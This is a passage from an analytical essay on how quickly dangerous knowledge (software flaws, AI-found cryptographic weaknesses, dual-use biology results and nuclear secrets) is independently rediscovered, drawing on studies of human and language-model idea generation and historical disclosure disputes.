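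A model can also find the same flaw but misjudge how dangerous it is. In Echo's test, GLM-5.3 rated one issue critical and Claude Mythos rated it high, while GPT-5.6 Sol treated it as documented behaviour rather than a flaw. Testing showed its severity was low. An attacker may likewise miss a serious flaw if their model lists it among dozens of false alarms.

Suppose there is a 12.7% chance that someone else finds a flaw in a given period, and AI makes searching easy enough to triple the number of independent searches. The chance rises to 1 − 0.873³, or about 33%. Searches with the same model are not independent, so the real increase would be smaller. AI also helps defenders find and fix flaws sooner, which leaves a second finder less time to do harm. The share of flaws that two parties eventually find could therefore rise while the share that attackers find before a fix falls.

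An increase is likely given these 2026 sources, but they do not measure it. Echo ran its models side by side on three projects, while Herr and colleagues counted reports from anyone over several years. Using Herr and colleagues' method to count 2026 duplicates for Chrome and Android would give a much better answer.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

On 21 October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that researchers found them during audits with OpenAI and Google models. *AI-Assisted Research Identified One of Two Critical PHP Flaws* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol to identify one of the two. The audits used models from two companies, but this does not show that both models found the same flaw.

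OpenAI also said that AI had found the problem before attackers did. That is hard to confirm, because attackers who already knew of it would have kept it quiet. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) recounts that word of the problem leaked early and that the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites. SC Media UK reported that by 26 October attacks had succeeded against servers that a researcher had left vulnerable as decoys, though there were no reports of mass exploitation. Attackers could by then learn from the leak and the published fixes, so these attacks don't show how soon attackers would have found the flaws on their own.

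### Published and secret findings in cryptography

In late 2026 AI companies made two sets of discoveries about cryptography and handled them in opposite ways. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on results that an unreleased Claude model had found in lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to withstand quantum computers. One paper describes a new attack, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break the two American standards that rest on lattices. The panel expects the attack to improve, and it advised organisations to continue moving to the new standards. Publication lets anyone check the results, but it also makes it impossible to measure how long others would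 have taken to find them.

Anthropic and OpenAI later disclosed other weaknesses only in outline, and neither company has named an affected algorithm. Their joint statement of 5 December describes these weaknesses as unrelated to the lattice papers and as no immediate threat to the public. The companies plan to move their own systems to newer encryption by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned. US agencies had already announced the discoveries in two notices on 2 December. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that a notice from three federal bodies said there was no immediate and widespread threat, while one from the NSA alone called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information.

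According to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026), the agency also wanted the companies to limit any further work to a small team coordinating with it. The joint statement announced no pause. It cites Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Goldwasser also doubts that such discoveries will stay within a few laboratories.

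Whether she is right about these weaknesses depends on their lead time, and the companies and the government may already have some of the evidence. If both companies found the same weaknesses, the dates they are withholding would show how quickly a second team with similar tools can find what the first team found. If they found different ones, each weakness might stay secret for longer, but many others could remain undiscovered.

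The test is also no longer clean, because everybody now knows there is something to find. Ablon and Bogart write that experienced exploit developers need only a hint that a particular piece of code has a flaw to find it. The December announcements are much vaguer, but they may still lead other laboratories to use their best models on cryptography. A later rediscovery would then show how long a secret lasts after a warning, which is at most as long as it would have lasted without one.

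A flaw's long survival is weaker evidence than it used to be that others won't find it soon. The weaknesses had always been there, and no one had published them despite decades of attempts to break widely used encryption. Someone who found one in 2020 could reasonably have concluded from this history that others would take a long time to find it. Once several groups have a new and much stronger way of searching, past failures with weaker methods are a much poorer guide to the next few years.

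### From flaws to biology and strategy

Security flaws are probably found twice more often than most specific ideas in biology are. Thousands of people examine the same browser code with automatic tools, and some of them earn money for each flaw, whereas a biologist with an unusual idea may have no rivals. Searchers can also confirm many flaws quickly by running the program, while a biological idea may need months of experiments. Someone else reported 6.9% of Chrome flaws within a month, but rivals beat only about 2.5% of ordinary research projects to publication in a year.

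But a flaw stops being dangerous once users install a fix, and many biological hazards have no comparable remedy. For an idea that stays dangerous for decades, a long-term rate, such as the 40% of flaws that outsiders found over the 14 years RAND studied, is more relevant than a rate for a few weeks, even if the 40% itself does not apply.

Strategic ideas, such as a way of combining existing technologies to cause harm, are even less like software flaws. People can think of them without special equipment, and two people may have the same general plan but differ on every detail. There is no dated public list of such ideas, and people get no reward for reporting them. The rate at which two people find the same idea could be much higher or much lower than for software flaws, so 6%, 13% and 22% are not reliable estimates of it.

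The effect of AI is also likely to differ between fields. Models can search most productively where a computer can easily check the answer, as with software flaws and mathematical proofs, so lead times will probably shrink first in those fields. In biology, a model may suggest the same idea to many people, but each of them still needs laboratory work to learn whether it is true. The need for laboratory work makes a hazardous method harder to rediscover, but it gives less protection against an idea hazard, because the idea alone can be enough to start someone on the work.

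## Do laypeople, experts and models come up with the same ideas?

Having a dangerous idea is weaker evidence than it seems that others will have it too. In a hypothetical field of 50 people, each person has a one in ten chance of thinking of each of 20 obvious ideas, and a one in a thousand chance of thinking of each of 2,000 remote ones. The average member has two obvious ideas and two remote ones, because each remote idea is very unlikely but there are many of them. The chance that at least one of the other 49 people also has a given idea is over 99% if it is obvious and about 5% if it is remote. Somebody who knows only that they had an idea should put that chance at about 52%, since the idea is equally likely to be obvious or remote.

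A finder usually also remembers how they reached the idea. If it came from applying a standard method to a well-known problem, it is probably obvious, while an idea that came from an unusual mix of jobs is more likely to be remote. The inference works best for people like the finder. Extending it to laypeople or to people using a language model requires evidence on whether these groups have the same ideas.

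### What people come up with separately

In *The Value of Crowdsourcing* (2012), Marion Poetz and Martin Schreier compared ideas for new baby products from a company's professionals with ideas from users who entered a contest. Executives rated all the ideas without knowing where they came from, and gave the users' ideas higher scores for novelty and customer benefit but somewhat lower scores for feasibility. So specialists can't assume that they have already had every idea an outsider might have. But the ratings measure only how new the ideas seemed to the executives, and an idea that is new to a company can be common among parents.

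In *Opportunity Spaces in Innovation* (2011), Laura Kornish and Karl Ulrich counted repeats in five sets of ideas, 1,368 in total, from people who had not seen each other's suggestions. They found little repetition, even when the topic was narrow. They used the pattern of repeats to estimate that an unlimited number of similar people would produce about 1,000 different ideas on the narrowest topic and more than 2,000 on the broader ones.

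They also found that ideas similar to many others tended to be more valuable, and that the most isolated ideas were generally not the best. Nobody seems to have tested whether this holds for harmful ideas. If it does, the most effective harmful ideas would also be the ones other people are most likely to think of.

Experts work on the same problem more often than they take the same approach to it. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared papers published in 2026 with the most similar other papers from that year, in four areas of AI research. Depending on the area, 19% to 28% of the papers addressed the same problem as at least one other paper, but only 4% to 7% took the same approach. Part of the gap arises because an approach is more specific than a problem. Still, a finder has better grounds for expecting others to ask the same question than for expecting them to answer it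 the same way, and with an idea hazard, asking the question may be the dangerous step.

### A model against expert researchers

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) ran the first large comparison of ideas from experts and a language model in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* They recruited 104 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. Forty-nine each wrote a research proposal on one of seven topics, and 79 reviewed proposals (24 did both). A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics. Si and colleagues then used a model to put every proposal into the same style. In a small check, experts who tried to tell the human proposals from the AI ones were right half the time.

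On a scale from 1 to 10, reviewers gave the human ideas an average of 4.84 for novelty and the model's ideas 5.64. Model ideas that one of the researchers picked by hand averaged 5.81. Both differences from the human ideas were statistically significant, whether Si and colleagues treated the review, the idea or the reviewer as the unit of analysis. The model's ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility, 6.34 against 6.61, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

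The experts probably did not submit their best ideas. Thirty-seven of the 49 came up with a new idea for the study, and on average they ranked it in about the top 43% of their past ideas. Reviewers also often disagreed. Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two groups and checked whether the groups agreed on which ideas belonged in the top and bottom quarters. They agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For papers submitted to a major AI conference, where reviewers could see experimental results, agreement on the same measure was 71.9%.

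*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) followed up by having 43 researchers each carry out a randomly assigned idea from the first study. The model had produced 24 of these ideas and humans the other 19. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each on their projects. Other experts then reviewed the finished projects without knowing whose ideas they were.

| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas on paper | Human ideas carried out | Model ideas on paper | Model ideas carried out |
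|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Once the ideas had been carried out, the model's ideas lost about a point for novelty, while the human ideas lost almost nothing. The human ideas ended up slightly ahead on every measure, but with only 43 projects, none of these final differences was significant. The model's ideas had scored higher for novelty only as written proposals. Reviewers of a dangerous idea normally see only the proposal, since they want to prevent anyone from carrying it out.

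### How much models repeat themselves

To get its proposals, the system in the 2024 study first generated 4,000 short ideas on each topic. The prompts included the titles of earlier ideas and an instruction not to repeat them, yet only about 200 ideas (5%) were distinct. Si and colleagues discarded an idea if its cosine similarity to an earlier one was above 0.8. This score compares lists of numbers that roughly represent the meaning of each text. It is near 1 for texts with almost the same meaning and near 0 for unrelated ones. Later batches contained progressively fewer new ideas, so running the system for longer would have added little. The people Kornish and Ulrich studied repeated each other far less, although the two studies define a repeat differently.

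Different models also give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models the same 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to a request was above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a social media page.

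These scores exaggerate the repetition. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) measured pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs also scored above 0.8, because answers to the same request share a subject and a format. The pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the convergence is real. Jiang and colleagues also had no human answers for comparison.

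Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models and had another model list what each metaphor compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6% (some answers offered several comparisons). A river also appeared in 90.2% of 2,150 answers from the original study. So the models had one dominant idea, along with many less common ones.

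Models' answers to creativity tests varied much less than people's, according to *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025), an earlier version of Wenger and Kenett's *Large language models are homogeneously creative* (2026). Individual answers can still be good. *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners* (Huang, Liu and Yang, 2026), a review of the field, reports that models beat the average person in most comparisons but not the best people.

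Models from different companies may also be growing more alike. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) tested 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. On a task that asked for unusual uses of everyday objects, the average distance between answers from different companies' models (1 minus their similarity) fell from about 0.50 among the earliest models to below 0.40 among the latest. On a broader set of requests, the distance fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. Patel and colleagues compared whole lists of uses, so some of the larger drop may come from models adopting the same layout and length.

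By contrast, three companies' models mostly found different software flaws in Echo's test, perhaps because a large program has many places to look and each search covers only some of them. A request for one good idea leads most models to the same few likely answers.

Prompting also affects how varied a model's ideas are. Shen, Druckmann and Zou (2026), in *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning*, collected 150 solutions to each of 50 research problems from three models. On a measure that discounts near-duplicates, the 150 solutions amounted to about six different ones. When the models first looked for analogies in other fields, the figure rose to about 16. Careful prompting can therefore get someone well beyond a model's usual answers. However, in *IDEAFix* (2026), some prompts made individual ideas more novel, but different companies' models still proposed similar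 solutions.

### Whether models reach the ideas that people reach

If models had the same ideas as people, a finder could estimate how obvious an idea is by giving a model the problem and counting how often the idea came up. So far the evidence suggests that models' ideas differ from people's.

Zhong and colleagues gave six models the research literature up to the end of 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of the models' proposals with papers people published in 2026. The proposals matched the ideas in those papers only about 18% as well as the papers matched each other. Generating many more proposals barely improved the match. DeepSeek-V4-Flash proposed work on the same problem as 1% to 3% of the human papers and took the same approach as fewer than 1%.

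Most of the six were small or cheap models, and the strongest models of late 2026 might do better. Within the study, though, newer or more capable models did not match more human ideas. The oldest, Llama 4 Scout, matched the most, although reviewers gave its proposals the lowest ratings. Reviewers also expected proposals that matched no human paper to be the least successful. Kornish and Ulrich similarly found that the most isolated ideas were generally not the best.

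Models also tend to propose different kinds of idea than people do. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026) started from 11,683 published papers and identified a few earlier works that had probably inspired each one. Nine models then read summaries of those earlier works and proposed an idea. Between 47% and 64% of each model's ideas were based on a need to connect separate lines of work, compared with 12% of the human ideas. People more often replaced a faulty component or separated two things that others had treated as one.

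Two of the models, from different companies, produced ideas more similar to each other (0.83) than to the human idea from the same starting point (0.72 and 0.78). Letting models reason for longer made them less like people; for example, one model's share of connecting ideas rose from 50% to 71%. The comparison is a little unfair, because the human ideas had been through months of work and peer review, whereas the models answered in one attempt.

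Some idea hazards are connections between familiar facts, so models may suggest them more often than people think of them. But most connections that models propose will be harmless or useless, and the study does not show how often models would find a particular dangerous one.

Asking a model to play a hundred different laypeople is a poor way to estimate how many real laypeople would have an idea. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), simulated groups wrote less varied metaphors than every group of real people. Sampling more randomly brought the models closer to human variety, but only by making their writing less fluent.

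How often a model gives an idea is more useful for estimating how many of its users will see it. Suppose one person in 10,000 would think of a certain answer to a question, and a model gives that answer one time in 20. If a million people think about the question alone, about 100 will come up with the answer, but if all million ask the model once, about 50,000 will see it. Comparing time to a pickpocket may be a harmless example, since it appeared in about a sixth of the models' answers and is probably much less common among people.

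Models can also make an idea less common. If people accept a model's first suggestion and stop thinking, fewer of them may reach ideas outside its usual answers than if they had worked alone. Widespread use of a few models could therefore shorten the lead time for some ideas and lengthen it for others. A finder who reached an idea with a model's help should suspect that its lead time has been shortened. All these experiments used harmless requests, so they don't show how models would respond to someone planning harm.

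### Tests of harmful inventiveness

Psychologists use the term "malevolent creativity" for original thinking meant to harm others. In a typical test, participants read about somebody treating another person unfairly, then have a few minutes to list original ways of getting back at the offender.

Researchers score originality in different ways. In *The inhibitory effect of moral emotions on malevolent creativity*, four raters gave an idea two points if it made up no more than 1% of the sample's answers, one point if it made up 1% to 5%, and none if it was more common. In *Transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) targeting the postcentral gyrus*, four trained raters rated each answer's originality from 1 to 5. *Creative, Antagonistic, and Angry?* uses a combined score that counts only ideas that are both malevolent and original.

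A finder needs to know how many people would have the idea, and counting how often it appears measures this more directly than asking raters how surprising it seems. But small samples give poor estimates of how common rare ideas are. If one person in 200 would think of something, a sample of 100 people has a 61% chance of missing it. An idea that appears once in such a sample could be one that occurs to one person in 50 or to one in 5,000.

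*Antecedents of malevolent creativity*, a meta-analysis, suggests that the number of harmful ideas people produce may depend more on the situation, such as whether something has provoked them. The originality of those ideas may depend more on lasting traits, such as openness to experience and a general ability to think of many different answers. If so, anger might lead more people to think of the common ideas without helping many of them think of the rare ones. The tests it covers need no technical knowledge, so they provide little evidence about how often people would think of an idea that depends on specialist training.

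Scores on such a test are also only weakly related to behaviour. *Generating, evaluating, endorsing, and implementing malevolent creativity* cites correlations of 0.14 to 0.36 between test scores and what people report doing in daily life, so the scores account for only about 2% to 13% of the differences in reported behaviour. People may not report the worst of what they do, but thinking of a harmful idea is clearly very different from carrying it out.

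### The Nth Country Experiment

The American nuclear weapons laboratory now called Lawrence Livermore once tested whether a few capable physicists who knew nothing of secret weapons work could design a credible nuclear weapon from public information. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), the project ran from May 1964 to April 1967. The three physicists who took part had recently finished their doctorates and had little or no experience of nuclear physics.

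After about three person-years of work, they had a design on paper that the laboratory considered credible (National Security Archive, 2003, *1960s "Nth Country Experiment"*). In *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, the historian Wellerstein (2012) sums up the official report, which became widely known in 2003, as saying that weapon design held essentially no secrets any more.

The experiment is a rare direct test of how obvious a dangerous idea is. The laboratory chose people with known training, gave them the problem but not the solution, limited them to public sources and measured how long they took. Asking the laboratory's own weapon designers to judge in hindsight how obvious the solution was would have been much less reliable. But the experiment used only one small team, so it does not show how many such teams would succeed.

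The physicists also had doctorates, computer support and years to spend on the problem, which many other people would lack. They knew from the start that such weapons worked, so the experiment tested whether they could find a method, not whether they would have the original idea. They never had to obtain the materials or build anything. The National Security Archive describes the conclusion as applying to a government with limited resources that wanted nuclear weapons, which is very different from a lone amateur.

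### Having an idea, seeing that it matters and acting on it

To do harm with a dangerous idea, a person first has to recognise that it is worth pursuing, which is difficult. The expert reviewers in the 2024 study barely agreed on which ideas were good, and in the follow-up, an idea's score before the work was done was mostly a poor guide to its score afterwards. Many people may think of a dangerous idea and then forget it because they don't see what it could do.

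An example with invented numbers shows why this matters for disclosure. Suppose 1,000 people want to cause harm. One in ten would think of a certain idea, one in five of those would see that it matters, and one in 20 of those could carry it out. On average, that leaves one person who can act. If a model mentions the idea to all 1,000 in a long list of suggestions, without comment, 200 see that it matters and ten can act. If a published paper explains to all 1,000 that the idea is dangerous, 50 can act.

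In this example, the attention hazard alone raises the number of people who can act from 10 to 50. The example assumes the three abilities are unrelated, which is unlikely. People with the skill to carry out an idea are probably also the most likely to have it and see its value, so the true increase from publication would be smaller.

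## How good were past judgments that dangerous knowledge was new or already known?

The experiments on hindsight and on idea generation used puzzles, household objects and harmless research topics. The surviving records of judgments about dangerous knowledge come mainly from disputes among scientists, editors and officials over whether a finding was new. In a few cases, later evidence shows who was right.

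### Mousepox and the claim of predictability

Ron Jackson, Ian Ramshaw and colleagues in Australia were looking for a way to control mouse numbers. In 2001 they reported that a mousepox virus they had genetically modified killed even vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so people worried that a similar change could help smallpox get past its vaccine. Jackson's team had not expected the result, but Müllbacher and Lobigs, two other scientists at the same institution, replied that anyone could have predicted it and that the team should not have tried the experiment.

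Müllbacher and Lobigs made this claim after seeing the result, when hindsight bias makes most results look predictable. But some evidence dates from before the experiment. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 4.0*, the research proposal said the modified virus might kill the mice, but called this unlikely because mice in earlier tests had been genetically resistant. An institutional biosafety committee and a national committee on genetic manipulation both reviewed the work and raised no concerns beyond routine containment. Jackson later pointed out that four earlier papers had described a similar effect in another pox virus.

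There is evidence for both sides. A specialist who knew the four papers had good reason to think the result fairly likely. Yet the team thought it unlikely, and two committees saw no reason for concern. The result was probably obvious to a few specialists but not to the people responsible for reviewing the risk.

Other people may have had similar knowledge and kept quiet. Lewis and colleagues mention stories of researchers who threw out their virus stocks after a surprising and potentially hazardous result, though nobody has documented how many. Ken Alibek, a former leader of the Soviet biological weapons programme, commented that one engineered microbe or another could overcome any vaccine, so at least the general idea was not new to someone from a state programme.

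Before publishing, Jackson and Ramshaw consulted Donald Henderson and Frank Fenner, two leading experts on smallpox, who saw no reason to suppress the work. The Australian government did not object either, partly because, according to Lewis and colleagues, another group might make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising the danger. That argument works only if other researchers could fairly easily think of the change but would not easily foresee its effect.

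The journal had published similar papers in 1996 and 1998, so nobody expected trouble. This time Ramshaw had mentioned the implications for smallpox vaccine in an interview with *New Scientist*, which prepared an article to coincide with the paper. Jackson thought the article sensationalised the work. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* (Rappert, 2014) recounts the Australian researchers' argument that studies before and after theirs showed how to make viruses more lethal. Those studies attracted little attention. The mousepox paper became famous at least as much for its publicity as for its novelty.

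### Two bird flu papers and one advisory board

In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin and Tokyo each made a form of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it. The teams used different methods but reached the same general conclusion at about the same time.

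The two teams did not come to the question separately, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a short lead time than an independent multiple discovery would be. Nature's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* (2012) describes how the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) convened a panel in 2006 that called for experiments on how bird flu might evolve to spread between people. The NIH then commissioned and funded both projects. The teams' agreement is some evidence of how soon a well-equipped laboratory could get the answer once funded, but very little evidence of how soon an outsider would have asked the question.

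The field was also small. In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a voluntary 60-day pause in such research (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). The pause lasted a year. A group of 39 people could hardly have paused the work if many other laboratories had been doing it.

The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent panel, whether the journals should publish the two manuscripts. Its members reviewed them for five and a half weeks, exchanging hundreds of emails and holding more than 24 hours of conference calls. In November 2011 they recommended that the journals publish the conclusions and share the methods and data only with approved scientists and officials. The vote was unanimous, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. The government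 passed the recommendation on to the journals in December, a step that CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* (2011) called unprecedented.

Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist on the board, told Nature that he had disliked the idea of withholding information until the evidence convinced him that the experiments were too easy to repeat. He was judging how easily people could copy the work after reading it, not how easily they would have thought of it on their own. Both matter because withholding protects most when an experiment is easy to copy but hard to think of.

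In March 2012 the board changed its advice, voting unanimously to publish a revised version of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish a revised version of Fouchier's. The NSABB (2012) said its main reasons were that the revised data did not seem to allow immediate misuse and that new evidence suggested knowing the mutations could improve the monitoring of wild viruses. Neither reason is about whether other people already had the knowledge or soon would.

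Some members doubted that the evidence had changed much. David Relman, who voted against Fouchier's paper, said no new data had made the virus look less dangerous to him. The board had also heard that export controls and other countries' freedom-of-information laws would prevent any quick system for sharing the details selectively, which left only full publication or none. Another member, Michael Osterholm, complained in a leaked letter that the review had been more about "how to get us out of this difficult situation". The board never published an estimate of how new the work was, so its reversal is not an example of a board correcting such an estimate.

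Natural evolution could also have produced the virus. Lewis and colleagues note that all the mutations in Fouchier's virus already existed in wild strains, though not together in one strain. In 2013 the US health department adopted rules under which it would fund such work only if the virus could arise through natural evolution. But nobody learns how to make a virus just because it evolves in a poultry market, so the novelty of the organism and the novelty of the knowledge need separate estimates.

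### A new toxin that nobody else could examine

In October 2013 Stephen Arnon's team at the California Department of Public Health reported the first new type of botulinum toxin in more than 40 years. They called it type H and said existing antitoxins did not work against it. With the agreement of the *Journal of Infectious Diseases*, they withheld its genetic sequence until somebody developed a treatment.

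Other specialists doubted the claim almost at once. Andreas Rummel of Hannover Medical School told NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin?* (2014) that the toxin might be a hybrid of known types. Eric Johnson of the University of Wisconsin, who had studied botulinum toxin for 30 years, wrote to the journal that nobody could judge whether a discovery was new without access to the materials. Arnon turned down both men's requests for access. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) first asked for the bacterial strain in 2011, to find out whether the country's stockpiled treatments would work. It received the strain in January 2014.

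In June 2015 a team from the CDC and the University of Wisconsin reported that an antitoxin already licensed in the United States completely blocked the toxin. The team also found that the toxin combined parts resembling two known types, according to CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre and news service at the University of Minnesota. Susan Maslanka, the study's first author, guessed that the Californian team had used an older antitoxin that had lost strength. A 2016 commentary, *Is the scare of the new botulinum serotype over?*, reports that scientists had confirmed the toxin was a hybrid but still disagreed about what to call it.

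The Californian team was right that no public database contained the sequence. But it justified secrecy with a different claim of novelty, that defenders had no treatment for the toxin, and that claim was wrong. The secrecy delayed the tests that would have exposed this mistake. Rummel said that laboratories needed at least part of the sequence to identify patients poisoned by the toxin.

The sequence remained unpublished for about 14 months. Scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration published it in December 2014, after hearing of the CDC's early finding that existing antitoxin worked. Paul Keim, a former chair of the NSABB, wrote that other scientists had to work out the sequence from scratch. The 14 months are a poor measure of how long an attacker would have needed, because an attacker would first have had to get the strain.

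Very few people made the estimate behind the decision. The health department at first told reporters that federal agencies had asked it to withhold the sequence, then admitted that they had not. One of the journal's reviewers agreed that immediate release was too risky but advised publishing everything after a year or two, since the paper had little value without the sequence. Keim praised the team for noticing the danger but thought it could have shared the strain earlier and the sequence in confidence, so that others could check the claim without the details becoming public.

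### Horsepox and "nothing new"

The horsepox dispute was about the opposite claim, that the work contained almost nothing new. David Evans of the University of Alberta and his colleagues built the horsepox virus from manufactured DNA, with money from Tonix Pharmaceuticals. Evans told the World Health Organization's smallpox committee about the work in November 2016, and the paper appeared in January 2018. Critics feared that it would help someone recreate smallpox, which officially survives in only two laboratories.

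Evans said in CIDRAP's *Step-by-step horsepox study stokes dual-use controversy* that "We haven't described anything that isn't well-known in the field" and that many scientists could do the same without a blueprint. He said in STAT's *Scientists Re-created an Extinct Virus* that nobody in the field was surprised and that he and others had been telling the World Health Organization for years that the technology could do this. Grant McFadden, a poxvirus expert who chaired the journal's review panel for risky research, told NPR's *Did Pox Virus Research Put Potential Profits Ahead of Public Safety?* (2018) that specialists in building genomes would call the advance fairly minor.

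Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford University, is one of those specialists, and he disagreed. He told NPR that the paper contained things he would not have known how to do and that nobody had done before. Seth Lederman, the head of Tonix, recalled that success had seemed "so unlikely" to him beforehand that the company may have spent less time on the implications than people would expect. His recollection does not fit well with the claim that everyone knew the method would work.

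The two sides were partly answering different questions. Evans seems to have been right that specialists had long believed someone could build such a virus. *Biosecurity implications for the synthesis of horsepox, an orthopoxvirus*, an outside analysis, describes the work as demonstrating capabilities that people had already assumed, though "not technically trivial". But Endy's evidence strongly suggests that some of the practical steps were not widely known, because if a leading synthetic biologist did not know them, many less skilled people did not either.

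A collection of steps can be new even if each step is familiar. Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, argues that publishing the full details of the horsepox work in one paper was unwise even if the technical advance was small. The horsepox paper also described how the team had overcome particular difficulties, which reduces the uncertainty for anyone who tries something similar. A reviewer who finds a published source for every step can still miss this kind of novelty.

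The journal's decision process made such a mistake more likely. McFadden and about half a dozen colleagues discussed the paper by email for a couple of weeks without consulting outside security experts. McFadden sat on the same World Health Organization committee as Evans and knew him well. At least one other journal had warned that the manuscript would raise security concerns. Casadevall, by then at Johns Hopkins University, said that editors who understand the science cannot necessarily tell how others might misuse it.

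Endy would not say which parts were new, because he did not want to draw attention to the most useful ones. In any public dispute about whether a dangerous paper contains something new, people who think it does are at a disadvantage, because they would have to point out the new part to everybody, while their opponents can freely cite earlier publications. A reader who counts only the published evidence will tend to conclude that nothing in the paper was new.

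Later events have not settled the matter. Tonix has since announced that it built vaccinia, another relative of smallpox. Koblentz writes in *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose* that hardly anyone seemed to notice. Because the same company was behind both projects, the second does not show that independent groups could have done the first.

### A measured lead time in cryptography

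We can't cleanly measure lead time from any of these disputes, because that requires one group to find something and keep it secret while another group finds it independently in public. Public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key, comes close to meeting this requirement. Mathematicians at the British intelligence agency GCHQ developed it in secret, and Americans developed it again a few years later.

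| Step | At GCHQ | In public | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The general idea | James Ellis, 1970 | Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, 1976 | about 6 years |
| A working system, now called RSA | Clifford Cocks, 1973 | Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, 1977 | about 4 years |
| A way to agree on a key in public | Malcolm Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | about 2 years |

GCHQ did not acknowledge its earlier work until 1997, so for two decades anyone who searched the literature would have concluded that the Americans were first. Diffie and Hellman were right that their idea had no public precedent, but GCHQ already knew of it.

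The gap was longest for the general idea. Ellis showed that such a system was possible in principle, but his colleagues spent about three years without finding a practical one. Cocks heard about the problem soon after joining GCHQ and solved it in an evening. His training in number theory suited the problem, so his speed doesn't mean that anyone could have solved it. But once a suitable person knew what to look for, the solution came very quickly.

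The gap before public rediscovery could easily have been shorter, because Ralph Merkle, a student at Berkeley, had been working on a closely related idea since 1974, independently of Diffie and Hellman. Few people outside government studied cryptography in the early 1970s, whereas far more people and models were searching for cryptographic weaknesses in 2026. The earlier gaps of two to six years are therefore no guide to how soon others would find the weaknesses that AI companies found that year.

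### Fission and a silence that gave itself away

German chemists published their evidence for nuclear fission in January 1939. Leó Szilárd, who had thought of the nuclear chain reaction several years earlier, saw that fission might make one possible. *One Study, Two Paths* describes how he discussed with other physicists whether to keep their results secret. He asked for silence because he feared that German scientists were close to reaching the same conclusions.

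He was right that others were close. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris was making the same kind of measurements, declined to withhold them, and published them that spring. Physicists in Germany soon wrote to their government about a possible nuclear explosive. Secrecy would have worked only if every capable laboratory had agreed to it, as in the unilateralist's curse, although the French had other reasons to publish besides an optimistic estimate of the risk.

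By 1940 American physicists had organised a voluntary system for holding back sensitive papers. In early 1942 Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the air force, looked through Western journals in a university library. He had helped discover that uranium sometimes splits without an outside trigger, and he wanted to see how others had responded. Nobody had responded, and the leading physicists in the field had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin in April.

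The physicists who stopped publishing had judged correctly that their results were new and useful. They seem to have thought less about what an expert reader could infer from a sudden gap in the literature. Flerov inferred from the gap that there was something worth finding, though he couldn't learn from it how to build a bomb. His letter was probably not decisive, because Soviet spies had reported on the British bomb project in 1941.

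Withholding a result also appears to have worked at least once. Szilárd persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish a 1940 measurement showing that a common material could work in a reactor. German physicists got a less favourable result when they measured it themselves, and turned to a substitute that was much harder to obtain. Historians disagree about how much this slowed the German project, since cost and other priorities mattered too. They can study the question only because both countries' wartime records became public.

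### Ideas that the experts assumed others had

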